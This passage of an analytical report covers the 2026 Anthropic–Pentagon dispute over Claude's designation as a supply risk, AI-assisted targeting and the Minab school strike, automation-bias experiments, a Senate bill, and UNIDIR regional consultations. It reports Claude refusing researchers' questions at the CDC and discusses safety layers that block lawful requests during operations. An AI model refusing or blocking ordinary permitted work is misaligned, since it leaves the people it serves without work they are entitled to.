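Steptoe reports that the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. Lin's order describes what appear to be the same two events differently. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to resolve the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned the operation in a conversation with a software supplier, but Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection. These events are weak evidence of how the military version of Claude would behave, but they were enough for the majority because the law only required Hegseth's judgment to be reasonable.

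Two of the appeals judges had also stressed Claude's unpredictability at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Gregory Katsas saying "the model is still unpredictable" and Neomi Rao calling it a "fundamental black box". Anthropic had given a similar reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model, so unpredictability alone would be a reason to exclude every supplier.

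### The position in December 2026

The designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force, while Lin's injunction blocks the other. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. News outlets had reported no decision by 4 December.

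Other parts of the government still buy from Anthropic. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported on 1 December that vetted public-sector security teams could now use Claude Mythos 5.2, a model that finds software vulnerabilities, on a government cloud service. This fits a concern about restrictions on military use, but is hard to reconcile with a fear that Anthropic would sabotage its own models.

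### Where the two assessments part

The six choices that every assessor makes show how little the two assessments overlap.

| Choice | Anthropic | The Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Whose losses count | Americans under surveillance and anyone hurt by a mistaken attack | US troops and their missions |
| Unit of analysis | Claude in two particular uses | The company, its terms and its future models |
| Harms | Wrongful attacks and excessive surveillance | Refusals, loss of service and altered models |
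| Baseline | Keeping Claude out of the two uses | A supplier that accepts every lawful use |
| Period | Current models and current law | Current operations and all later updates |
| Evidence | Training and testing of Claude | Negotiations, public statements and two incidents |

The most important difference is the unit of analysis, which is the model for Anthropic and the supplier for the Pentagon, so both sides could be right. Claude may be too unreliable to choose targets, and the Pentagon may be unwise to depend on a company that restricts how the military uses Claude. But replacing Anthropic addresses only the second problem, because the next supplier's model may be no better at choosing targets.

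Suppose Claude gives eight wrong answers and one refusal in every 1,000 urgent requests, while a replacement gives 12 wrong answers and never refuses. An assessor concerned with dependence would prefer the replacement, and one concerned with reliability would prefer Claude. An officer can see a refusal and look for another source, but may not notice a wrong answer. But a single refusal could be worse than the replacement's four extra wrong answers if nobody had time to look elsewhere.

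The baselines also differ on whether legality is enough to make a use acceptable. Under the Pentagon's clause, it is. Anthropic objected that a lawful use may still be unsafe, because lawmakers did not foresee it or because the model performs it badly. The Pentagon can reply that elected officials should correct the law, and that a company has no mandate to do it for them.

### What rival suppliers accepted

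Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the agreement's "safety layer" as "safety theater", though he was criticising a competitor that had just gained from his company's loss.

Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for generative AI, in December 2025. The department later added Grok and a military version of ChatGPT, according to the opinion newsletter Savage Minds. The newsletter quotes Joe Larson, an OpenAI vice president and former Pentagon official, as promising "clear safeguards, meaningful human judgment, and accountability for high-stakes decisions". That promise is much less specific than Anthropic's two prohibitions. Since January, Pentagon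 policy has required the "any lawful use" clause in contracts like these, although a supplier that accepts it may still build safeguards into its software.

Such safeguards could leave the Pentagon with a similar risk. A safety layer that can block lawful requests can also block one that an officer needs during an operation. If the layer only records requests, like the monitor in the military version of Claude, it can't prevent misuse. The department would have to know which requests each supplier's software blocks before it could conclude that switching had made it less dependent.

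Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google signed a brief supporting the company in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Two criticisms of judging a general-purpose model

*Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, published in The Cipher Brief, is by a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government. The former official argues that officials should stop judging AI in the abstract, and wants suppliers and the Pentagon to work together on tests for particular missions. The department would then approve a model for specific uses rather than certify it as generally "safe for government". A general model might coordinate the work, while specialised tools that had passed their own tests would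 carry it out.

This would make part of the dispute testable, since the two sides could agree on an error rate for a particular weapon and see whether Claude met it. But the article's claim that high-quality AI is the safest AI doesn't hold for surveillance, because the people being watched may have more to fear from an accurate system.

Testing by mission would also take a lot of work. A single team that spent six weeks on each of the Pentagon's 378 reported use cases would need almost 44 years, and suppliers would replace many of the models before it finished. The department would have to start with the most dangerous uses.

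In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) object to who decides how much risk is acceptable. Their paper for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, draws on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr thought technical experts in a democracy should measure risks and leave society to decide which to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed a limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. Governments have not agreed on a comparable limit for military AI.

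Starr also showed why adding up harm is not enough. Disabling one person for a year causes as many days of disability as disabling 365 people for one day, but people generally consider the first worse. He associated autocracies with decisions that simply add up the expected harm.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have filled the gap with their own standards. They say companies cite an arms race with China to justify faster adoption, and now use terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" for less demanding checks than those terms once described. Unlike NIST, Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a baseline, because AI fails in less predictable ways than people do. But a commander choosing between software and a tired analyst still needs to know which makes more dangerous mistakes.

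The Anthropic dispute only partly fits Khlaaf and Myers West's argument. A company did decide which risks were acceptable, but it wanted stricter limits than the government did. Hegseth's alternative left the decision to the executive branch, within existing law. Neither approach involved the public deliberation that Khlaaf and Myers West want.

### The case for developer evaluations

Developers know things about their models that a buyer may take months to discover. Amodei made this argument to Michael in January. He said the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing the department's military expertise. The argument is more persuasive for autonomous weapons than for surveillance, because knowing how Claude fails does not qualify anyone to decide how much surveillance a democracy should allow.

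The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the department and outside cloud providers also evaluate each new Claude model, comparing its answers with answers from earlier models and from people. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these evaluations. Independent testers can therefore use a developer's warning as a starting point.

Punishing a company for its warnings could also mean that the government receives fewer warnings. Seventeen former national security officials made this point in a brief described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They argued that no company could keep a commitment to safe development if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation.

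The conflict of interest that Khlaaf and Myers West describe is most serious when a developer declares its own product safe, because the developer profits from selling it. Anthropic's warning put its Pentagon contract at risk, and the company later estimated that the designation could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The company therefore probably believed its own assessment, though the assessment could still have been wrong.

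### What Senate bill S.4656 would require

Congress could make some of these decisions by law instead of leaving them to contract negotiations. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S.4656) on 2 June, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Armed Services. The bill will lapse if it has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027, although Congress could add its provisions to another act.

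The bill would give the Pentagon 180 days to set up a process for designating "high-consequence" uses of AI. These would include autonomous weapons, support for lethal targeting, certain cyber operations, some analysis of people inside the United States, and choosing targets for nuclear weapons or launching them. An official at least as senior as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to give written approval for each high-consequence application before deployment.

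The approving official would first have to ensure that the department had completed eight steps, as appropriate to the application:

- realistic testing, including against an adversary where feasible
- a legal and policy review
- a record of the intended missions, known limitations and failure modes
- procedures for operators to override the system or switch it off
- fallback plans
- logs that investigators could use
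- monitoring after deployment
- suitable training and doctrine

This is close to the mission-by-mission testing that the former intelligence official wants, but only for the most dangerous uses. It would also extend senior review to software that recommends targets, which is not covered by Directive 3000.09, the standard proposed in the Cipher Brief article. Both uses that Anthropic tried to restrict would probably need approval, at least in part, whatever a supplier's contract allowed.

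The eight steps set no maximum error rate, so the approving official would still decide what rate is acceptable. The Pentagon would normally have to notify Congress 15 days before first deploying a category of high-consequence AI, or up to 48 hours after deployment in extraordinary circumstances. It might therefore have to notify Congress about its first targeting assistant but not its second, even if the second used a different model and made different mistakes.

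## Humanitarian assessments of AI-supported targeting

The Senate bill would make a legal review one of eight steps before the Pentagon could use AI for lethal targeting. Humanitarian organisations put the law, and the people it protects, at the centre of their assessments. States have given the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) a mandate to protect and assist people affected by armed conflict. In its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the ICRC says it looks at the actual effects of a weapon or method of warfare, or at the foreseeable effects if nobody has used it yet. It considers combatants and detainees as well as civilians, but its concerns about targeting mostly involve civilians.

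Human rights groups more often start with a past strike and work back to its causes. For example, Amnesty International used satellite images to determine when a wall first separated an Iranian school from the naval base next door, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Such investigators can count deaths but rarely learn what the software showed the analyst. The ICRC can warn about a system before it harms anyone, but its submission doesn't estimate how often the harm will occur.

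### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* names three rules of international humanitarian law, also called the law of war, that apply to any use of force, with or without AI:

- Distinction: attackers must distinguish combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, such as homes and schools, and may direct attacks only at the former.
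- Proportionality: they must not attack if they expect civilian deaths, injuries and damage that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precaution: they must take constant care to spare civilians. This includes doing everything feasible to verify a target, choosing weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

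None of these rules contains an error rate. Killing two civilians may be proportionate if the strike stops a rocket launcher that is about to fire on a town, but probably isn't if it only destroys an empty army lorry. Feasibility also depends on the circumstances, since an officer under fire can check less than one who plans a strike weeks in advance.

The ICRC holds that people must make these legal judgments and remain accountable for them. It accepts that commanders may, and sometimes should, use software to inform those judgments. It judges such use by whether the people who plan and approve an attack can still assess all the information reasonably available to them. Someone who attacks solely because the software recommended it is a "human rubber stamp", even if the target happens to be lawful.

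### How an error moves through the targeting process

A target suggested by a decision-support system typically goes through four stages: nomination, verification, an estimate of civilian harm, and approval.

At the nomination stage, the software combines satellite images, phone signals and other data to propose a target. The ICRC points out that training data can lose their value quickly once fighting starts, because each side changes its behaviour to surprise the other. Travelling at night without a phone might indicate a fighter in the first week of a war, but by the fourth week it might indicate a fleeing family. A model that had learned the earlier pattern would then nominate civilians.

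An analyst next verifies the target against other sources, which works only if those sources are independent. If two tools draw on the same outdated database, a match between their results is no further evidence that the target is valid. The ICRC warns that an error can cascade in this way when several systems contribute to one decision.

Some armed forces already use computers to estimate how many civilians an attack would kill. The estimate depends on the earlier stages being right. If the database lists a school as a barracks, planners may treat everyone inside as a combatant and expect almost no civilian deaths.

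Finally, a commander weighs the expected harm against the military advantage and may approve the attack, change the weapon or the timing, or refuse. The commander in this example sees a verified target and a low estimate of civilian deaths. Both come from the same mistaken record, although they look like separate reassurances.

A faster tempo makes each stage less likely to catch errors in the software's nominations. For example, an analyst with an hour to check a nomination can request a new satellite image and call another agency, while one with six minutes can only reread the file.

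| | 100 nominations a day | 1,000 nominations a day |
|---|---|---|
| Time per nomination | 60 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Wrong nominations | 5 | 50 |
| Share of errors caught (assumed) | 80% | 40% |
| Wrong targets approved | 1 | 30 |

Ten times as many nominations lead to 30 times as many wrong approvals. With ten times as many analysts, wrong approvals would rise only tenfold, but armed forces often adopt AI targeting software partly to manage with fewer people.

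### Published accounts of Israeli systems in Gaza

According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Israel has used two decision-support systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants. Early press reports claimed that operators had only seconds to decide whether to strike a target that Lavender had generated. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect, citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders accepted under their rules of engagement. The Israeli military said in 2024 that it did not use AI to identify suspected terrorists, and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

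If Kahn and colleagues are right, the main question for a humanitarian assessor is what threshold commanders set for approving strikes, rather than how fast operators work. If commanders approve strikes on people whom a well-calibrated system rates as 90 per cent likely to be fighters, about one in ten of those people will be a civilian unless someone finds further evidence, however long the operator looks at the screen. Outsiders can't check what threshold Israel used or how accurate the system was, so the public accounts are much better evidence that these systems existed than of how many deaths they contributed to.

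### The school strike in Minab

There is more evidence about the American strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, which two Tomahawk missiles hit on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 deaths. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports more than 150, including at least 123 children, and calls the attack the American targeting error that killed the most children this century.

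The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* explains what went wrong, drawing mainly on Bloomberg's reporting on an internal Pentagon investigation. The school stood on land that once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images later showed walls, separate entrances and a playground, and an intelligence analyst reportedly noticed some of the changes as early as 2019. But the analyst recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military.

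The mistake was then harder to catch because the Trump administration had ordered an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalise targets, and the military had cut its civilian-protection staff. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials told Bloomberg that some US Central Command personnel also relied too heavily on AI, especially Maven, and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

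Central Command's Admiral Brad Cooper said that humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when. Palantir, which makes Maven, said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials told Semafor that humans were to blame, not AI. These replies may all be correct, and no public report shows that AI chose the school by itself. But wrongly expecting software to check the data is an example of the over-reliance that the ICRC warns about, even if the software works as its maker intended.

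Under the precautionary rule, it matters whether planners could feasibly have discovered the mistake. Reuters found that the school had its own website and was active on social media, so a search of public sources might have revealed the mistake. The ICRC recommends using such sources to learn where civilians are, especially in cities, and suggests that AI could help collect this information.

Military Times also reports that Claude, used within Maven, ranks targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. A lawyer could use the draft to save time on routine wording. But if an officer only signs it, nobody has made the judgment that the law requires. Military Times does not link these drafts to the Minab strike.

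The account of the investigation comes from unnamed officials, and its details could change when the Pentagon publishes its report. The Straits Times reported in October 2026 that senior officials intended to hold the report back until at least after the midterm elections, while the Pentagon said the inquiry was continuing. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress include provisions meant to force its release. A UN-backed fact-finding mission has separately found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, one in Minab and another in Lamerd that killed 22 people. That standard of proof is lower than a criminal court's, and the finding concerns the attacks rather than the software.

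### An automation-bias experiment in nine countries

Investigators can rarely establish how far an officer trusted a machine, so researchers have tried to measure this trust in experiments. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The Russian and Chinese samples included only urban adults.

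Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did the following ten times:

1. They saw a partly hidden aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to identify it.
2. They usually received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers told them that this adviser had undergone extensive testing and training or was still being tested and trained, and decided at random whether the advice would be right.
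3. They kept or changed their answer. In some rounds they received no advice and could not change it.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Among those who received AI advice, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence, since people who know a little about AI may think they understand it without recognising its limits.

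Self-confidence also affected how often participants changed their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice round right did so 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. Participants changed their answers about three percentage points more often in harder rounds.

Some of the advice was right, so the 16 per cent figure could mean that experienced people were better at recognising bad advice, or that they more often ignored advice, good or bad. One result favours the first explanation, at least for people who had done badly in practice. When advice led them to switch between a right and a wrong answer, the share of switches to the right answer rose from about 50 per cent among those with the least AI background to nearly 70 per cent among those with the most.

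### Future officers and the general public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of cases, while the other group did so in 9.0 per cent.

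These percentages understate the danger because they include rounds where the AI was right and this error was impossible. In rounds where the AI was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate a rate of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI. A trained officer might therefore accept about one wrong recommendation in 12.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of cases. This figure probably overstates their distrust. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and about 44 per cent of all rounds had AI advice, which gives about 519 easier rounds with advice. Kahn and colleagues report 516, so they seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's first answer. A cadet who answered correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as having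 rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

The cadets' better result is encouraging, but the study doesn't show what caused it. They had more AI training than the public and took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. They were not tested in combat or while tired on a night shift. Participants also identified the aircraft themselves before seeing the advice, whereas an analyst using a targeting tool often sees the tool's answer first. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, such as failing to question a target because the software gave no warning. Bloomberg's sources describe an error of this kind at Minab.

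### The claim that AI reduces civilian harm

People also misidentify targets without AI, and in at least one case more trust in a machine would have prevented the deaths. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

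The ICRC accepts that well-designed software, used carefully, may reduce civilian harm. It suggests tools that track where civilians are and alert troops to them, or that recognise emblems such as the red cross. Software could also help planners choose a weapon with a smaller blast. A source cited by Bloomberg said that after the Minab strike came to light, Palantir built tools to re-examine intelligence and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Such a tool might have prevented the strike on the school if it had been connected to the 2019 note.

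The available figures on targeting systems provide little support for the broader claim. Kahn and colleagues write that Maven reduced the time an Army corps needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. The reduction in staff described earlier was also a hundredfold, but neither figure measures harm to civilians. In the Pentagon's own data, human analysts were more accurate than Maven. An analyst working with Maven could be more accurate than either alone, but those data don't cover that combination. Airwars found no evidence that AI targeting reduced civilian harm in Somalia.

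Khlaaf and Myers West call the military technologies behind such claims untested. In *Algorithms of war*, Stewart and Hinds (2023), a military and a legal adviser at the ICRC, also examine the claim critically and question the supposed benefits of a faster tempo.

Even if AI makes each strike safer, the total harm depends on the number of strikes. If *N* is the number of targets and *e* the share of them that are wrong, then

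wrong strikes = *N* × *e*.

Suppose people working alone choose the wrong target in 4 per cent of strikes, and people using AI do so in 2 per cent. If the AI also increases the number of strikes from 100 to 1,000, wrong strikes rise from 4 to 20. An army that halves its error rate will still hit more wrong targets if it more than doubles its strikes.

A defender of AI could reply that the army would have hit the same 1,000 targets anyway, only more slowly. In that case the AI would reduce wrong strikes from 40 to 20, and a shorter war might save further lives. The disagreement is partly about whether faster targeting helps an army finish a fixed list sooner or makes the list longer. Investigators could examine this by comparing the number and type of targets, as well as the error rate, before and after an army adopts the software.

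### Why a robust system can fail the humanitarian test

In the example of the ten analysts, the software is right 95 per cent of the time whether it nominates 100 targets a day or 1,000. If it were equally accurate in rain, in the dark and against camouflage, a robustness tester would give it the same excellent score at either volume. But the analysts would wrongly approve one target a day at the lower volume and 30 at the higher. To reduce the 30 to one without giving the analysts more time, engineers would have to raise the software's accuracy to about 99.8 per cent.

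Good test results may also make people less careful. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers told them that the adviser had undergone extensive testing. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Trusting a tested system more is sensible if the tests resembled the task, but a good score on pictures of tanks could lead an analyst to trust the same software's judgment about a building.

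Safety engineers would require the human check to be highly reliable. Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce a standard scale on which a safeguard at the lowest level may fail in 1 to 10 per cent of the cases where it is needed, and a safeguard at the highest level may fail in 0.001 to 0.01 per cent. In the example, the unhurried analysts miss 20 per cent of errors and the hurried ones miss 60 per cent, so neither check would reach the lowest level. A check at that level would let through at most 5 of the 50 wrong nominations.

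Some errors also do far more harm than others. If the school in Minab had been the only wrong target among the first day's 1,000, the targeting process would have been 99.9 per cent accurate, yet that one error would still have killed more than 150 people. A test that gives every image equal weight would count misidentifying the school as one error, the same as misidentifying an empty shed.

The ICRC also wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose users can't understand, predict and explain how the weapons work and what effects they will have, because such users can't limit those effects as the law requires. An opaque weapon could therefore fail to meet this standard even if it performed very well in trials. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) notes that armed forces have generally used autonomous weapons against objects such as radars and warships,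 in places without civilians. It warns that using AI in targeting could erode existing legal limits.

The ICRC recommends that developers simulate realistic civilian behaviour as well as enemy deception, observe how users interact with the system, and look for automation bias. Developers should also, it says, repeat the tests whenever the intended use changes or results in combat fall short of expectations, and tell users if they have tested the system only in simulation. The ICRC also recommends that states include decision-support systems in their legal reviews of weapons. Even with these measures, a test could not determine whether a particular strike was proportionate, because the military advantage and the people nearby are different each time.

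## How states in five regions rank the risks

Governments disagree about which dangers of military AI deserve attention first, although the ICRC applies the same rules of war to every armed force. UNIDIR's taxonomy left states to rank the dangers, and the institute has since helped run two rounds of regional consultations, in 2024 and 2025. Each round prepared for a summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands and South Korea hosted the first of these summits in The Hague in 2023.

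Afina, in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, summarises the 2025 round. Officials met in Seoul for the Asia-Pacific, Geneva for Europe and North America, Islamabad for West Asia and the Middle East, Nairobi for Africa, and New York for Latin America and the Caribbean. Many of the risks they raised were the same everywhere, including escalation, cyberattacks and breaches of international law. Their priorities differed:

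- Many Latin American and Caribbean states wanted international talks to focus primarily on risks.
- Several states in West Asia and the Middle East were deeply concerned about AI and nuclear weapons.
- African states concentrated on the spread of AI to non-state armed groups, such as insurgents.

This is only a loose ranking. The Latin American priority is about how much of the agenda risks should take up, while the other two are each about a particular danger. Afina names no comparable leading risk for the Asia-Pacific or for Europe and North America, and she doesn't count how many states held each view.

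### Security, mandate and capacity

Governments rank the risks differently partly because they expect to fight different kinds of wars. *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance*, Afina's report on the 2024 round, cites an estimate of more than 30 conflicts in Africa that involve armed groups rather than two opposing states. Such groups could use AI for logistics, financing and disinformation as well as in combat. A robustness test would miss this risk because it comes from armed groups using AI that works well.

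The concern about nuclear weapons also has a regional background. Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons, co-hosted the meeting in Islamabad. States raised the lack of trust in South Asia and the possibility that AI would speed up a conventional conflict until it turned nuclear. Experts at the accompanying round tables attributed recent escalation in the region partly to AI-driven capabilities.

Armed forces also have different mandates. Several Latin American participants said that their region has no wars between states, so their armed forces mainly do other work, such as building airports. Some states there objected to listing greater lethality among the "opportunities" of responsible AI. Elsewhere, some governments argued that modern warfare makes it irresponsible not to adopt military AI, as long as they use it lawfully.

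An army's mandate affects which law matters most. An army that mainly fights organised crime works largely under human rights law, which also applies in peacetime. The ICRC's three rules on attacks apply only in armed conflict, so an assessment based on them would cover little of what that army does.

Technical capacity matters because most of the states consulted expect to buy military AI from abroad. They worried that models trained on foreign data wouldn't reflect local conditions, and that they had limited ability to check what they buy. Small Caribbean states had raised a related problem in 2024. They sometimes accept help from larger countries in fighting crime, but often learn little about the AI those countries use.

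Most of these explanations come from the participants themselves, and the causes overlap. A country with few engineers and an active insurgency might fear armed groups both because it is already fighting them and because it would struggle to defend its networks against them.

Governments that fear the same risk may still want different responses to it, and a count of how often each region raised the risk would not show this. Latin America has a treaty-based nuclear-weapon-free zone, and several states there objected to the mention of nuclear weapons in the 2024 summit's outcome document because it might make the weapons seem legitimate. Representatives of other regions wanted REAIM to discuss AI and nuclear weapons informally, and thought it would be easy to make progress on the subject.

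### Comparison with the 2024 round

In 2024, Latin American states placed a distinct emphasis on armed groups, which they linked to organised crime. They also worried about AI's effect on human rights and the UN's development goals. African states disagreed about AI in nuclear command, which some ranked first and others considered less relevant to the continent. In Asia, some states stressed misuse by malicious actors, while others stressed humanitarian harm or regional and nuclear stability.

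Concern about armed groups therefore appears to have shifted from mainly Latin America to mainly Africa, but the change may be smaller than it looks, because all five meetings in 2024 discussed these groups and participants across regions raised them again in 2025. The organisers also grouped states differently in the two years. In 2024 the Middle East shared a meeting in Istanbul with south-east Europe, the South Caucasus and Central Asia, so the prominence of nuclear weapons in 2025 may partly reflect which states attended.

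In the earlier round, three regions also drew different legal conclusions from the same threat. African states emphasised human rights, especially those in the African Charter. States at the Istanbul meeting worried about how to hold armed groups accountable and compensate their victims. Latin American states emphasised the right to life in police operations, although some feared that new prohibitions would stop them from using AI against armed groups.

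By 2025, more governments had national AI strategies, and the discussion had moved towards putting principles into practice. Participants paid more attention to suppliers because a company's choices about data and testing can determine much of a system's risk before any government buys it.

### A vote on ten safeguards

UNIDIR tested these priorities in a procurement exercise at all five meetings. Participants played officials in a fictional, escalating conflict who had two months to buy three AI systems:

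- electronic-warfare equipment that disrupts an enemy's radio, infrared and radar signals
- a swarm of stealthy uncrewed vehicles that tracks the enemy's smuggling
- a decision-support system that advises commanders, including on the use of force.

For each system, every participant chose three of ten assurance measures, meaning contract terms and checks intended to make the system dependable. UNIDIR then divided the votes for each measure by all the votes that the region cast for that system:

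share = votes for the measure / all votes cast by the region for the system.

This prevents a large meeting from outweighing a small one. If eight people cast three votes each and seven of them choose the same measure, it receives 7 of the 24 votes, or 29.2 per cent. The highest possible share is 33.3 per cent, which a measure receives if everyone chooses it.

The table shows the lowest and highest regional share for each measure, in per cent.

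| Measure | Electronic warfare | Surveillance swarm | Decision support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular legal reviews | 3.0–23.3 | 6.5–25.0 | 16.1–18.5 |
| Regular performance reviews | 12.6–20.8 | 15.6–18.5 | 8.8–16.1 |
| Audits by an independent third party | 0–13.3 | 0–4.5 | 1.1–16.1 |
| Buyer takes over all maintenance | 3.3–17.0 | 3.1–16.7 | 0–14.7 |
| Buyer takes over decommissioning | 0–2.2 | 3.0–6.5 | 0–4.4 |
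| Access to training data and test records | 0–20.7 | 9.4–18.2 | 3.2–17.1 |
| Digital forensics after incidents | 3.7–18.2 | 6.1–9.4 | 7.0–19.4 |
| Supplier responsible for lasting reliability | 13.3–29.2 | 12.5–23.9 | 7.4–20.9 |
| Supplier discloses vulnerabilities found after the sale | 10.6–14.7 | 4.2–15.6 | 3.2–20.0 |
| Backdoor for the supplier to monitor the system | 0–2.1 | 0–4.5 | 0–1.6 |

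Afina writes that votes on electronic warfare concentrated most consistently on reliability, maintenance, and access to data and test records. Her regional figures fit this description poorly. In Europe and North America, those three measures together received 23.3 per cent of the votes, less than the 30 per cent an even spread of votes would have given them. Nobody at the Latin American meeting voted for access to data and test records.

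The reasons behind the votes for maintenance are hard to infer. Participants from West Asia and the Middle East gave it between 12 and 15 per cent of their votes for each system, compared with about 3 per cent in Europe and North America. Several participants from West Asia and the Middle East explained that government agencies do much of the region's research, and that they wanted to keep suppliers and foreign powers from interfering. African participants gave maintenance at least as large a share for every system. Since most of the states consulted expect to buy from abroad, some of these votes may instead reflect a fear of depending on foreign suppliers. Most participants who wanted to take over maintenance admitted that their countries lacked the staff for it.

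### Does naming the use narrow disagreement?

Participants voted only on named uses of military AI, not on military AI in general. Averaging each region's shares for the three systems gives a rough substitute for a general vote. For legal reviews, these averages range from 10.4 per cent in West Asia and the Middle East to 18.7 per cent in Latin America, a gap of 8.3 percentage points. The gap for decision support alone is 2.4 points, compared with 20.3 for electronic warfare and 18.5 for the swarm.

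The disclosure of vulnerabilities follows the opposite pattern. Its regional averages are 7.3 points apart, compared with gaps of 4.1 points for electronic warfare and 16.8 for decision support. Averaging also smooths out chance differences, which makes regions look somewhat closer when no use is named.

Across all ten measures, the average gap between the highest and lowest region is 11.5 points for electronic warfare, 10.2 for decision support and 8.2 for the swarm. When the use is named, regions therefore agree more on some measures and less on others. Regions also agreed on a few points whatever the system, such as giving very few votes to a supplier's backdoor.

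Roughly half of the participants in every region chose legal reviews for decision support. Participants connected decision support directly with the law of war because it can influence who is attacked, which may explain the agreement. West Asia and the Middle East had the largest difference between electronic warfare and decision support. The percentages there correspond to only 2 of 22 participants choosing legal reviews for electronic warfare, compared with 12 of about 23 for decision support.

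The regions' disagreement about disclosure is harder to explain. About 19 of 32 participants in the Asia-Pacific wanted suppliers of decision-support systems to disclose new vulnerabilities, but apparently only one of about ten in Europe and North America did. The Europeans and North Americans gave more votes to forensics and outside audits, which might also reveal weaknesses. They may have feared the same failures as the Asia-Pacific participants but preferred other ways of finding them.

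### How much the votes can support

The groups were small. Latin American shares for electronic warfare are all multiples of 1/24, which implies 24 votes from eight people. Each system received between 24 and about 32 votes in that region and in Europe and North America. One Latin American vote on decision support equalled 3.7 percentage points, more than the 2.4-point gap on legal reviews. The regions probably broadly agreed, but the figures are this close partly by chance.

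Large gaps between regions can also arise by chance. Ten measures, three systems and ten pairs of regions give 300 comparisons, so a reader who looks only at the widest gaps will tend to overestimate the disagreement.

The published figures also contain an error. The European and North American shares for decision support add up to only 93.4 per cent, about two votes short of the 31 that the percentages imply. If both missing votes were for disclosure, the region's share would rise from 3.2 to 9.7 per cent. The lowest share would then be Africa's 6.2 per cent, still almost 14 points below the Asia-Pacific's. If both were for legal reviews, the gap on that measure would grow from 2.4 to 5.5 points. In either case, the regions would still differ more on disclosure than on legal reviews.

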